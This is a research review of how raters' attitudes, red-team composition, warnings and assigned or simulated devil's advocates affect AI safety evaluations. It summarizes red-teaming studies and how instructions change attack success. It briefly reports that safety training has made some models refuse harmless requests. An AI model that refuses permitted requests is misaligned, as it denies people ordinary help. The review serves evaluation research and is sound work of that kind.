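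Much of the work on chatbot and image safety has recorded raters' demographics but not their attitudes. In DICES, Aroyo and colleagues had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers recorded raters' age, gender and ethnicity as stand-ins for experiences that are hard to measure directly, so the data cannot show whether attitudes would have explained more of the disagreement.

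The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, which included rating very quickly and giving every conversation the same label. Excluding raters who gave only one label is sensible quality control, but it would also remove a sincere skeptic who considered every conversation unsafe.

The majority vote of the remaining ordinary raters differed from a safety expert's judgment on 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% it was the other way round. The majority was therefore much more lenient than the expert, though some individual raters may have agreed with the expert and been outvoted.

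*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes DIVE, a similar dataset for AI-generated images, in which 637 raters from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity rated 1,000 prompt-image pairs. It also records demographics but not attitudes. When raters were asked how harmful they personally found an image, the probability that a woman gave a higher rating than a man was 0.55, and the probability that a Black rater gave a higher rating than a white rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For the youngest generation compared with the oldest, it was 0.503. Overall reliability was only 0.24, but the researchers had deliberately chosen images that divided earlier raters, so ordinary images would probably cause less disagreement.

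*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) comes closer to measuring attitudes. It links chatbot ratings from 1,500 people to a survey of their backgrounds, their familiarity with language models and how they want a chatbot to behave. The participants had no guidelines on what makes a good response. However, as Saakyan and colleagues point out, they rated their own conversations, so no two people judged the same one. Different ratings could therefore reflect different preferences or just different conversations.

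In 2026, Saakyan and colleagues reanalyzed these datasets and four others. They searched 1,062 candidate papers and found only eight datasets with both demographic and geographic information about raters. They assigned each rater to a cultural zone by country, using published results from the World Values Survey. The table shows how much of the variance between raters each kind of information explained. The DICES figures are for a larger set of 990 conversations, rated by people in the United States and India.

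| Dataset | Demographics | Cultural zone |
|---|---|---|
| DICES | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| D3CODE | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| PRISM | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| DIVE | 8.9% | 2.6% |

Across all eight datasets, demographics explained an average of 5.25% of the variance between raters, and cultural zone explained 5.08%. Each left more than 90% unexplained. Attitudes could account for much of the rest, but these figures don't show that they do. Country is also a crude measure of what a person values.

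Small average differences can still matter for particular items. In most of the datasets that allowed the comparison, raters from just one of four broad cultural groups would probably have judged about 10% of the items unsafe. For example, all five raters from one group found a comment about the Roman Catholic Church offensive, and none of the eight from another did. But some groups could have as few as three raters, who can easily split this way by chance. When the researchers required a probability above 0.7 instead of 0.5, the share fell to about 3%.

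Newer methods try to describe each rater individually. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) proposes inferring a short written description of a rater's values from their past ratings and using it to predict their next ones. This could help a developer that already employs the rater. It is less useful for recruitment, because the description may capture habits that no questionnaire would have revealed beforehand.

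### Disagreement among trained raters

Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether an AI's medical answers met particular criteria. Differences in the physicians' strictness accounted for just 2.4% of the variance. Ignoring the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Choosing stricter or more lenient physicians would hardly have changed the results.

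The criterion accounted for another 15.8% of the variance, leaving 81.8% unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret this remainder as pattern and occasion noise, but their model has no term for the individual answer, so it also includes real differences in quality between answers. A rough correction can be made from how often two physicians disagreed about the same answer, which was about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no judgments, the variance due to disagreement is half that rate, or 0.11, and the total variance was 0.18. Disagreement therefore made up about 60% of the total, and nearly all of it depended on the case rather than on the physician's general strictness.

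Such disagreement might come from attitudes that matter only in some cases, from differences in knowledge, or from chance. The test questions are also known to contribute. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. A developer could therefore remove some of the disagreement by writing better questions.

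Personal strictness may affect physicians judging specific criteria less than members of the public judging offensiveness. But training does not guarantee agreement. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), 27 clinicians read a chatbot's replies to simulated users with mental health problems and rated how concerning the replies were. The correlation between two clinicians' ratings of the same replies was just 0.41. Definitions don't guarantee agreement either. Davani and colleagues gave half of their participants a definition of extremely offensive language, and ratings still differed significantly between regions.

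### When two ratings are defensible

Raters can seem to disagree even when they see an item the same way. Guerdan and colleagues use the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where one person considers more than one rating reasonable. For example, a rater might think a comment is toxic if it was meant seriously and harmless if it was sarcastic. A form that allows only "toxic" or "not toxic" makes them pick one, so their answer doesn't show that they found both reasonable.

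Suppose two panels judge such a comment. In the first, 40% of raters consider only "toxic" reasonable and 60% only "not toxic". In the second, 20% accept only "toxic", 40% accept only "not toxic" and 40% accept both. If those who accept both split evenly when forced to choose, 40% of each panel will choose "toxic". Yet 60% of the second panel considers "toxic" reasonable, compared with 40% of the first. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers cannot recover the ratings people consider reasonable from forced choices unless the form tells raters what to do when more than one applies. They recommend adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions, or letting raters select every answer they find reasonable.

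A skeptical evaluator and a comfortable one might both consider a reply borderline, but the skeptic might flag it while the other lets it pass. Their labels would differ even though they noticed the same things.

How people resolve such doubts can also affect which AI system a developer chooses to replace human raters. In a toxicity task, the AI judge that best matched people's forced choices was 30% less consistent with their decisions than the judge that the usual method ranked second worst. The size of this error depends on assumptions that Guerdan and colleagues had to make, because the existing human ratings did not show how often people who chose one answer would also have accepted the other.

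### Information about harm, or error?

Researchers who treat disagreement as information argue that a reply can harm some people and not others. In the example of religious mockery, A, B and C may belong to the mocked religion, and a developer who relied on the majority label would see no problem. Aroyo and colleagues therefore do not assume that differences between raters are biases to remove. If an item is labeled safe and only one cultural group finds it unsafe, Saakyan and colleagues count it as a missed problem.

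Others try to correct for differences between raters. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking AI answers about animal health, estimates how severely each annotator rates and adjusts their ratings of potential harm. This makes sense if one annotator uses high scores more freely than another. A developer also has to decide whether to release a reply and can't follow incompatible ratings. Raters trained in a common policy can agree quite well. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), an average of 4.09 out of five expert raters gave the same rating to an AI-generated image. This shows that experts can apply similar standards, but those standards could still overlook harm to someone.

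The two approaches can be compatible if they apply to different parts of the variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends recalibrating or removing a judge whose ratings are always higher or lower than the others', and looking more closely at cases on which particular judges disagree. The judges in that study were AI models, but the advice also suits people. It would preserve the objections of A, B and C, who may not be unusually strict overall.

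Deciding what to do with a consistent minority is harder than finding one. The raters in the study by Sap and colleagues who saw little racism in anti-Black posts were also fairly consistent, and presumably sincere. Sap and colleagues consider it a mistake to flag African American English as toxic, because the dialect is not inherently offensive and flagging it disadvantages its speakers. This argument is about language and harm, and the ratings alone could not have settled it. In D3CODE, Davani and colleagues explicitly decline to treat any cultural group's labels as more correct than another's.

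### What a recruiter can infer

These studies show that recruiting people by attitude can change what a panel flags. Suppose a developer split the 641 raters in the study by Sap and colleagues in half by how harmful they thought hate speech was. Given the correlation of 0.53, the halves' average racism ratings of the anti-Black posts would differ by about 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large difference to get from a short questionnaire. Recruiting by demographics would be much less effective for getting a particular view, because attitudes overlap so heavily between groups.

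General distrust of AI is much less certain to have a comparable effect. The strongest predictors in that study were beliefs closely related to what participants were judging, while empathy, a broader trait, was a weaker predictor. If ratings of chatbots follow the same pattern, a question about whether chatbots should claim to have feelings would better predict who flags such claims than a general question about trusting AI would.

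Even a large difference in flags would not show that skeptics were right. Higher sensitivity (d′) to breaches of a written standard would be a good reason to hire them to enforce it. If they objected to replies that the standard allows, the developer would need other evidence, such as reports from the people those replies affect, to decide whether to change the standard.

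## Does the make-up of a red team change what it finds?

Unlike raters, who judge material prepared by someone else, red teamers also decide what to ask, so their disposition could affect both what they look for and how they judge the answers. The make-up of a red team does seem to affect what it finds, at least when members differ in local or professional knowledge. There is much less evidence on the effects of trust, unease and hostility. No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to red teams by disposition, and studies comparing different kinds of tester have usually changed something else at the same time.

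### Searching and recognizing

A red teamer can miss a problem by never exposing it or by failing to recognize it. If e is the share of a tester's conversations that expose a particular problem, and r is the chance of recognizing it each time, the chance of reporting it at least once in n independent conversations is:

1 − (1 − e × r)ⁿ

Suppose two testers hold 100 conversations each. The first exposes the problem in 2% of them but recognizes it only half the time. The second exposes it in just 0.5% but recognizes it every time. The first has a 63% chance of reporting the problem at least once, and the second has a 39% chance. The second tester would still look far better in a rating experiment, with a hit rate of 100% against 50%.

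A researcher can separate searching from recognizing by having one group of judges read every tester's transcripts. If the skeptics' transcripts contain more problems, the skeptics searched better. If everyone's transcripts contain the same number of problems but the skeptics report more of them, the skeptics were better at recognizing problems or had a lower threshold for reporting them. Studies that let testers grade their own success can't make this distinction.

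A red team's instructions also affect what it finds. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and listed thirteen ways in which the instructions and set-up varied. The list includes the testers' expertise and incentives but not their attitude to AI. They then had an AI attacker make 22,500 attempts on five models, using 45 versions of the instructions. The attacker was always the same, but its attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they defined harm. Two human teams with the same make-up could therefore report different problems if their instructions differed.

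### What a crowd found and missed

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 American crowd workers tried to make Anthropic's models say harmful things. They made 38,961 attempts, but about 50 workers made roughly 80% of them, or about 620 each, compared with about 28 for each of the others. A developer who recruited equal numbers of skeptical and comfortable evaluators could therefore get almost all of its attacks from one group. Limiting the number of attempts per person would prevent this.

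Skill also varied widely. The researchers scored the harmfulness of the models' replies automatically and estimated that some workers were much better than average at drawing out harmful replies and others much worse. Nobody knows why, because the researchers collected demographic information anonymously and could not link it to the attacks. They did not report measuring the workers' attitudes to AI.

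The automatic scores matter because people often disagreed about which attacks had worked. When three reviewers read a sample of transcripts, agreement among their yes-or-no verdicts and the attacker's own was only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A worker who reported many successes may just have had a low threshold for calling an attack successful.

Even this large crowd missed some kinds of attack. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to misuse the models' ability to write computer code, though the models had learned from code as well as ordinary text. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, also found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the crowd's data. The researchers suggest that recruiting more domain experts might have led to attacks involving code. They had also kept the instructions open-ended to encourage creativity, and just mentioning code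 in them might have prompted such attacks.

It is similarly hard to compare crowds with experts. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six publicly reported exercises and found three types of team: selected experts, crowds, and language models that attack other models. The crowds tended to concentrate on risks where they could succeed quickly, while experts explored risks in more detail. But crowd workers typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, while experts had few limits on their time, and two of the exercises lasted six or seven months. None of the six exercises gave a crowd open-ended instructions and plenty of time, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference came from the people.

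### Testers from the groups at risk

The *STAR* study came closer to a controlled comparison. It had 225 Americans try to make a chatbot break rules, including rules against hate speech and stereotypes about a particular race or gender. In half of the attacks on a group, the attacker belonged to that group. Separate annotators then judged the transcripts, and the researchers compared the judgments of annotators from the targeted group with those of outsiders.

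| Measure | Members of the group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Hate speech conversations judged to break the rule | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotype conversations judged to break the rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

Members of a group were not significantly better than outsiders at attacks targeting that group. However, every attacker received instructions on which rule to break and which group to target, so they had little freedom to look in different places. The experiment measured success at assigned targets, so it doesn't show which attackers would have thought of other targets.

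Membership did affect the judging. Across both rules, members flagged 45% of conversations and outsiders 39%, according to the paper's main table (its text gives 30% for outsiders, which seems to be a mistake). Members more often objected to indirect references to their group and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, so members were not just stricter about everything. The researchers describe the members' judgments as more sensitive, but the study had no independent standard to check them against.

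Local testers might help more when outsiders don't know what would offend people. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states to have students look for harmful pictures made by image generators. The students used an interface modeled on an earlier online contest so that the researchers could compare the results. They reported harms that existing safety categories don't cover, such as pictures that violate religious norms or contain ominous symbols. In a preparatory session, for instance, some Nigerian participants objected to a picture of a cat's eye because cats are locally associated with witchcraft.

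The comparison with the contest is loose because there were 524 students and 104 contestants, and the students submitted almost nine times as many pictures. The researchers also trained the students, encouraged them to use local metaphors and symbols, and reviewed their prompts every week. A larger group with this guidance would probably have found some new harms even if its members had been no different from the contestants. The cat's eye example is more persuasive because a tester who didn't know the association could have studied the picture at length without seeing a problem.

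### Discomfort as a guide

One small study describes how unease could guide red-teamers' search for problems. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of prestigious universities in the capital. Applicants had to describe times when this stereotype had made them uncomfortable. Their unease was about a prejudice rather than about humanlike machines.

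Each participant had 45 minutes to make a chatbot express the prejudice. They judged that they had succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts. Several drew on incidents from their own lives. When a reply gave them the same uneasy feeling as real discrimination had, they took it as a sign to ask further questions. Even so, many classified a reply as safe when it upset them but seemed factual.

This plausibly explains how a disposition could influence a search, but without a comparison group it doesn't show that the participants found more than others would have. Those who scored higher on a measure of sensitivity to bias made more successful attacks, with a correlation of 0.49, but with only 20 people the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.77. Participants also graded their own attacks, so the sensitive ones may simply have been quicker to call a reply prejudiced.

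One participant said that people who had not experienced the stereotype could not ask deeper questions about it. *STAR* gives some reason to doubt this, since members of the targeted group had no significant advantage as attackers. But most Americans know the common stereotypes about race and gender, while outsiders may know less about how people talk down to graduates of regional universities. The Korean participants could also choose the situations they tested.

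Only one participant wanted to stop early, and 14 said 45 minutes was too short. But their distress rose considerably during the task, and five had reactions that led the researchers to recommend further support. At the university in Punjab, Rastogi and colleagues paid for access to a counselor, and about 39% of the students used the service. The people whose discomfort makes them useful may also be the ones the work hurts most, which limits how long an employer can reasonably ask them to continue.

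### Knowledge, motive or access

An outsider, such as a domain adversary, may report a problem first because of what they know, what motivates them, or because they encounter situations that a developer's testers never see. The best-documented cases point to different explanations.

Medical knowledge most likely explains what clinicians found at a workshop in August 2024. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes how 46 people, 18 of them with clinical backgrounds, worked in 12 groups with at least one clinician each. In about two hours, they found 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful replies from models already in public use. In one case, GPT-4o favored a knee replacement for a patient whose pain probably came from sciatica or another condition that the operation would not treat. Most laypeople would have found this advice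 reasonable.

In another case, a participant gave GPT-4o the same X-ray twice, labeled as before and after surgery, and the model described a marked improvement in the spine. Anyone could see the error, but it probably took someone familiar with spinal surgery to think of the test. Clinical knowledge can therefore help people expose a problem or recognize it.

Balazadeh and colleagues asked participants to act as well-meaning users who wanted to help patients, so the clinicians did not need to be hostile to find problems. The paper does not report participants' attitudes to AI. Every group included a clinician, so the workshop can't show how many of the 32 problems other people would have found.

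Access may matter more than skepticism when a problem depends on ordinary use. Kim and colleagues recount that the operator of Luda Lee, a South Korean social chatbot, temporarily suspended it after the public criticized its discriminatory remarks about marginalized groups. The people who complained could see how it behaved with the public, which a test before release can only imitate. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that tests outside real use can miss harms that arise when a system adapts to a particular person. A skeptic testing with a new account would also miss these harms, because the system would not yet have adapted to them.

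Motive better explains some findings about face analysis. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) reports that companies improved their commercial systems after an outside audit publicly identified differences in how well the systems worked for different groups. The companies had at least as much access to their own products as the auditors did, and presumably knew how to compare error rates. The auditors may have looked because they cared more about the answer. Publicity also gave the companies a reason to act, whether or not they already knew about the differences.

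Better tools can sometimes replace special motivation. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a tool that lets ordinary users compare the images a generator produces from different prompts. Users did not notice that pictures of "Pakistani people" were of much lower quality than pictures of "Indian people" until they saw both sets. Of the 164 reports they submitted, 74% involved such comparisons. Someone who did not already suspect the generator could find this kind of fault if the interface made comparison easy.

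It is rarely possible to confirm that a developer's own testers missed a problem that an outsider reported. Of the six exercises in the 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues, only three published specific examples of harmful behavior, and only one published a full set of attacks. A problem can therefore be new to the public but already known to the developer, who may have judged it unimportant or failed to fix it.

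None of these cases compared hostile experts with equally knowledgeable experts who welcomed the system, so we can't tell how much of what the hostile experts found came from their motive and how much from their knowledge.

### Who chooses and pays the outsiders

Developers seem to use domain experts less than these cases might suggest they should. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, and none reported working with experts from outside computer science specifically to red team language models, although some had done so on other projects. *Organization Matters* (2025) drew on a different group of 15 practitioners. Six worked at technology companies, five at universities, two at independent red-teaming firms and two on government projects. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year. The researchers found them through social networks and referrals, so the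 proportions may not be typical.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public red-teaming exercise from 2024 that was open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make language models fail in three settings, for example by giving harmful advice about food. The organizers then chose a team for a second, in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers. This is a sensible way to find skilled attackers, but people score well in set scenarios by producing the failures that the organizers already have in mind, so the organizers may miss someone who would have found an unexpected one.

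Kennedy and colleagues favor public exercises partly because in-house teams may lack diversity and rely on the developer's categories of harm. Distance from the developer may also help people notice problems. *Putting Privacy to the Test* (2026), a guide to checking whether research data are anonymous, suggests using people who did not work on the original project because they may be less prone to confirmation bias. It adds that people who know the data may find specific weaknesses faster. This is advice rather than an experimental result, and it concerns people's relationship to a project, not their temperament.

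Payment can influence even testers with no loyalty to the developer. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their workers for each set of five conversations, and some workers reused a template with small changes, which let them earn more in less time. *STAR* paid for time instead, to remove the incentive to rush. Neither study tested how the method of payment affected results, but paying for time seems better suited to finding unusual problems.

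A bigger concern is who provides the money. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere ran the image project in Ghana, Nigeria and India, and the models it tested included some of Google's own. The students did not know which model had made each picture, which should have limited favoritism. But the researchers also paid the universities, taught the students what counts as a harm and gave feedback on their prompts. A developer that does all this has a lot of influence over where outsiders look, even if it has no wish to hide failures. Factory auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid, but nobody seems to have measured whether AI red teams also report fewer problems when the developer pays.

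Outside testers also depend on developers for access. Developers have given some experts versions of a model without its safeguards, while crowds have had to use ordinary interfaces. An outsider who wants this deeper access, or a chance to test a model before release, needs the developer's cooperation even if someone else is paying. In the second public exercise, companies applied to have their models tested, so a company that feared the results could stay away. The Korean participants needed no permission because they attacked chatbots already in public use, but such testing can only find problems after release.

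Independent testers may also have little power over what happens next. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because of conflicting interests, while an external team might recommend it but be unable to enforce it. All six exercises in their review found harmful or risky behavior, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Those decisions may still have been right, since developers may have fixed the problems or reasonably accepted the remaining risk. But outsiders could seldom check, because developers often gave few details of their fixes.

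### Striking failures and common ones

Critics often object that hostile testers produce dramatic failures that ordinary users would never encounter. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns against treating red teaming as a competition to collect clever "gotcha" failures. The objection has some support. *STAR* sorted conversations from three red-teaming projects into themes, along with real conversations that users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. The table shows the share of each set that belonged to two of the most common themes in the flagged conversations. The DEF CON figures come from a public contest at a hacker convention in 2023.

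| Source of conversations | Advice and recommendations | Images and software |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints from real users | 30% | 13% |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 0.5% | less than 0.1% |
| DEF CON | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| *STAR* | 1.3% | 0% |

These two themes made up about 44% of the complaints but less than 1.5% of each red-teaming set. Some of the gap comes from the design of the projects rather than the testers. *STAR*, for example, did not let testers upload files and directed them toward other subjects. The projects also tested different models. Red teamers in all three projects were told to attack, so the figures don't show that personal hostility makes findings less representative.

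Users' complaints are an incomplete guide too, since a patient, for example, may not recognize bad medical advice. Users also flagged refusals to answer, which a red teamer would often count as the chatbot behaving well. Feffer and colleagues cite evidence that efforts to prevent harmful replies have made some models refuse harmless requests, such as a question about where to buy a can of Coke. A developer who responds too broadly to a rare but striking failure may therefore introduce a minor problem that users encounter often.

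The usual reply to the objection is that finding a failure and estimating how often it happens are separate tasks. Attackers in the study by Ganguli and colleagues reported success in about 35% of attempts, but that doesn't mean 35% of ordinary conversations would go wrong. Participants in the medical workshop recorded harmful replies but not adequate ones, so the workshop could not estimate frequency. When the organizers tried the same prompts two to four months later, many no longer produced the problem, in some cases even on the model where participants had first found it.

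To estimate how often a failure occurs, a developer needs a random sample of ordinary conversations and judges who can recognize the failure. The judges can learn what to look for from a hostile tester's report. Sampling alone is a poor way to discover rare failures. If a failure does not appear in 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, at the 95% confidence level. In a system that holds a million conversations a day, that would be up to 300 failures daily. A hostile tester who finds one shows that the failure can happen, but the developer still has to find out how often it does and how much harm it causes.

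## Can an instruction or a simulated skeptic replace a real one?

Instead of recruiting skeptics, a developer could tell its current evaluators to be skeptical, appoint one of them to argue against the system, or prompt a language model to act as a critic. Any of these would be easier than measuring the attitudes of a large pool of applicants. All three can produce more objections, but the evidence that they help people tell real faults from imaginary ones is patchy. Nobody appears to have compared them with recruited skeptics.

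### Telling people to be skeptical

*Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) reports four experiments by researchers at Paderborn University in Germany, with 61 students in a laboratory and 70 people online. Participants sorted 216 images into two categories without help, then did so again in a later session with advice that supposedly came from an AI. In two experiments, the images were abstract shapes whose category depended on color, proportions and curvature. In the other two, participants had to tell real photographs from AI-generated pictures. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%.

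The researchers told all participants beforehand that the AI was very good at the task but could make mistakes. Those in the distrust group also read that some errors might be obvious to humans and that intuition was useful for spotting the others. The researchers advised them to use the AI cautiously and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

According to the paper's abstract, this instruction worsened performance, but the difference was very small. The advice raised participants' d′ (sensitivity) by an average of 0.85 with the instruction (uncertainty range 0.78 to 0.93) and 0.89 without it (0.82 to 0.95), and the ranges largely overlap. As in the earlier study of faces, d′ here measures how well people judged the images, not how well they judged the advice. Wrong advice hurt both groups about equally, while right advice helped the distrust group slightly less. Only one of the four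 experiments favored the instruction.

The instruction does not seem to have made people more distrustful. The two groups gave similar answers when asked to rate their trust and distrust five times during the task, and they followed the advice equally often. The experiments therefore show that a few sentences at the start may fail to create skepticism, but they provide little evidence about what skepticism would do. Participants who reported more distrust did sort the images better, but noticing mistakes could have caused the distrust, as in the chatbot study by Yazan and colleagues.

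Warnings had more effect in a simpler task. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes three experiments with 175, 198 and 243 people. Participants pretended to be clinicians and decided whether tissue samples showed an invented disease, which depended only on whether most cells were dark or light. A supposed AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong about ten, all of which had the same 60–40 split between the two colors.

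In the first experiment, participants who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the samples where its advice was wrong. That figure was 20% for those who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, and 29% for those told nothing about the AI's accuracy. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased.

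In the table, a hit means rejecting wrong advice, and a false alarm means rejecting right advice about samples with the opposite 60–40 split, which should be about as hard to judge. The rates come from the published averages, and d′ and c (threshold) are calculated from those rates.

| Experiment | Information about errors | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% are wrong | 87% | 7% | 2.60 | 0.17 |
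| First | None | 71% | 5% | 2.20 | 0.55 |
| Second | General warning | 83% | 6% | 2.51 | 0.30 |
| Second | None | 70.5% | 6% | 2.09 | 0.51 |
| Third | General warning | 68% | 5% | 2.11 | 0.59 |
| Third | None | 65% | 3% | 2.27 | 0.75 |

In the first two experiments, the warned groups had a lower threshold and higher sensitivity. The third repeated the warning from the second, but it made no significant difference while the AI was giving advice. Participants then judged more samples alone. On samples that the AI had misjudged, the unwarned group was still wrong 24% of the time, compared with 15% for the warned group and 6% for people who had worked without the AI throughout. The warned group did not differ significantly from either of the others. Vicente and Matute regard this as evidence that the warning protected people from picking up the AI's bias, but the result is also compatible with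 the warning having no effect.

The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the contrast with the Paderborn experiments. People could judge the tissue samples by looking at them. Without AI advice, participants in the third experiment were wrong about only 4% of the samples that the AI misjudged in the first phase, so a warning only had to persuade them to rely on their own judgment. In the Paderborn experiments, the advice improved people's sorting considerably, so someone who rejected it might well replace a right answer with a wrong one.

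The comparison groups also differed. In the tissue experiments, the unwarned groups read nothing about possible errors, but both groups in the Paderborn study knew the AI could make mistakes, so that study compared a mild warning with a stronger one. The stronger warning also encouraged people to use their intuition, which may be a poor guide to unfamiliar shapes.

A warning may also need repeating. *Interacting with fallible AI* cites a 2024 experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed visible throughout the task reduced overreliance (accepting wrong AI output). In a study by Metzger and colleagues, a disclaimer shown only beforehand did not change people's attitudes toward a chatbot's answers.

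An instruction to be skeptical would therefore probably help evaluators who can recognize a fault once they look for it, such as a wrong total in a table. It is less likely to help a layperson judge a legal argument. It could also make people doubt good systems. In research cited by Vicente and Matute, an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

### Appointing a devil's advocate

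In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that sincere critics are more useful than devil's advocates, who are assigned to argue against the prevailing view. Her example is the Catholic Church, which created the role in 1587 to challenge candidates for sainthood and abolished its traditional form in 1983. When the Church later considered Mother Teresa, it instead heard from the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud.

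Nemeth's first experiment on the question, begun in 1998, used a personal injury case. Participants, who all favored low compensation for the victim, exchanged arguments about the amount by computer, but the researchers had written all the other members' messages. In some groups, one supposed member argued for a high amount, either from conviction or as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request, using the same arguments in both cases. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter then listed thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who faced the devil's advocate thought of more reasons to support their original view.

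In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), devil's advocates assigned by the experimenter were less effective than authentic dissenters, even when listeners knew that the advocate believed the argument. The advocate's own opinion was either unknown, opposed to the assigned position or the same as it. Participants discussed a management problem and then proposed solutions. Those who had heard an authentic dissenter produced more and better solutions than those who had heard any of the three kinds of advocate.

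Every dissenter used the same script, so the experiment could only measure how listeners responded. A real skeptic might also have thought of different objections. The results are relevant to evaluators who discuss a system together, but not to those who report separately without hearing one another. They also don't show that sincere dissent leads to more accurate judgments, because the researchers measured people's thoughts and proposed solutions rather than the faults they correctly identified.

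An assigned critic may well find fewer faults than a sincere one. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that people can struggle to argue for something they don't believe and may offer superficial objections. Their colleagues may also come to dislike them for constantly disagreeing.

Later experiments used groups whose members really disagreed. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), researchers asked 201 employees and managers which option they preferred, then formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from mainly seeking information that supported the option they favored. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) also report that a devil's advocate reduces this bias, but less than real disagreement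 does. Choosing members by their existing views is closer to recruiting skeptical evaluators than assigning someone a skeptical role is, but these views were about a particular decision rather than lasting attitudes.

A devil's advocate still seems better than no dissent. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, also say that earlier research favored the technique over relying on experts without organized conflict.

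Assigning a devil's advocate may also work well alongside real disagreement. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups that repeatedly divided money between two options. Groups were less inclined to persist with a losing choice when their members had started with different preferences and one of them also played devil's advocate. Perhaps the role made it easier to voice objections that members already had.

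More effort might make an assigned critic more useful. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment company that requires a memo against each stock it has decided to buy. The writer spends several days on the memo and must answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this close to authentic dissent. This is an anecdote rather than a controlled test, but an AI developer could ask an evaluator to spend a few days making the case against releasing a system.

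Nemeth has similar doubts about red teaming, because red teamers are playing a role. But a red teamer can often show colleagues a prompt that makes the system fail. If the prompt causes the failure every time, colleagues don't need to believe the red teamer is sincere. Sincerity probably matters more when the evidence is ambiguous, such as when evaluators disagree about whether a chatbot's affectionate manner is harmful.

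### Asking a language model to object

If a language model plays devil's advocate, no group member has to risk being disliked for it. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said the model made them feel less alone in disagreeing. But its effect on the groups' decisions was subtle, and another participant wondered whether the model was worth the mental effort.

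The prompt can determine whether a simulated skeptic's verdicts provide any information about errors. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) prompts the model to challenge the group gently, using facts already under discussion. *RedDebate* (2025) instead instructs a "devil" agent to reject other models' answers whether or not they are correct. If the agent obeys, its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%, so its verdicts are useless for detecting errors. Its arguments may still draw attention to a real problem, but someone else has to judge them.

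Less extreme instructions can also lead a model to criticize sound material. *When Roles Fail* (2026) examined models told to defend or attack political statements. The defenders often abandoned their role when a fact contradicted the statement, but the critics kept attacking 78% of the time when the facts supported it.

A model can also sound skeptical without changing its verdict. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) describes pushing models toward a skeptical character by adjusting their internal activity. In one example, a model stopped flattering the user and said it "must respectfully disagree", but when it had to choose between two options, it gave the same answer as before. A developer testing a simulated skeptic should therefore measure it by its decisions rather than its tone.

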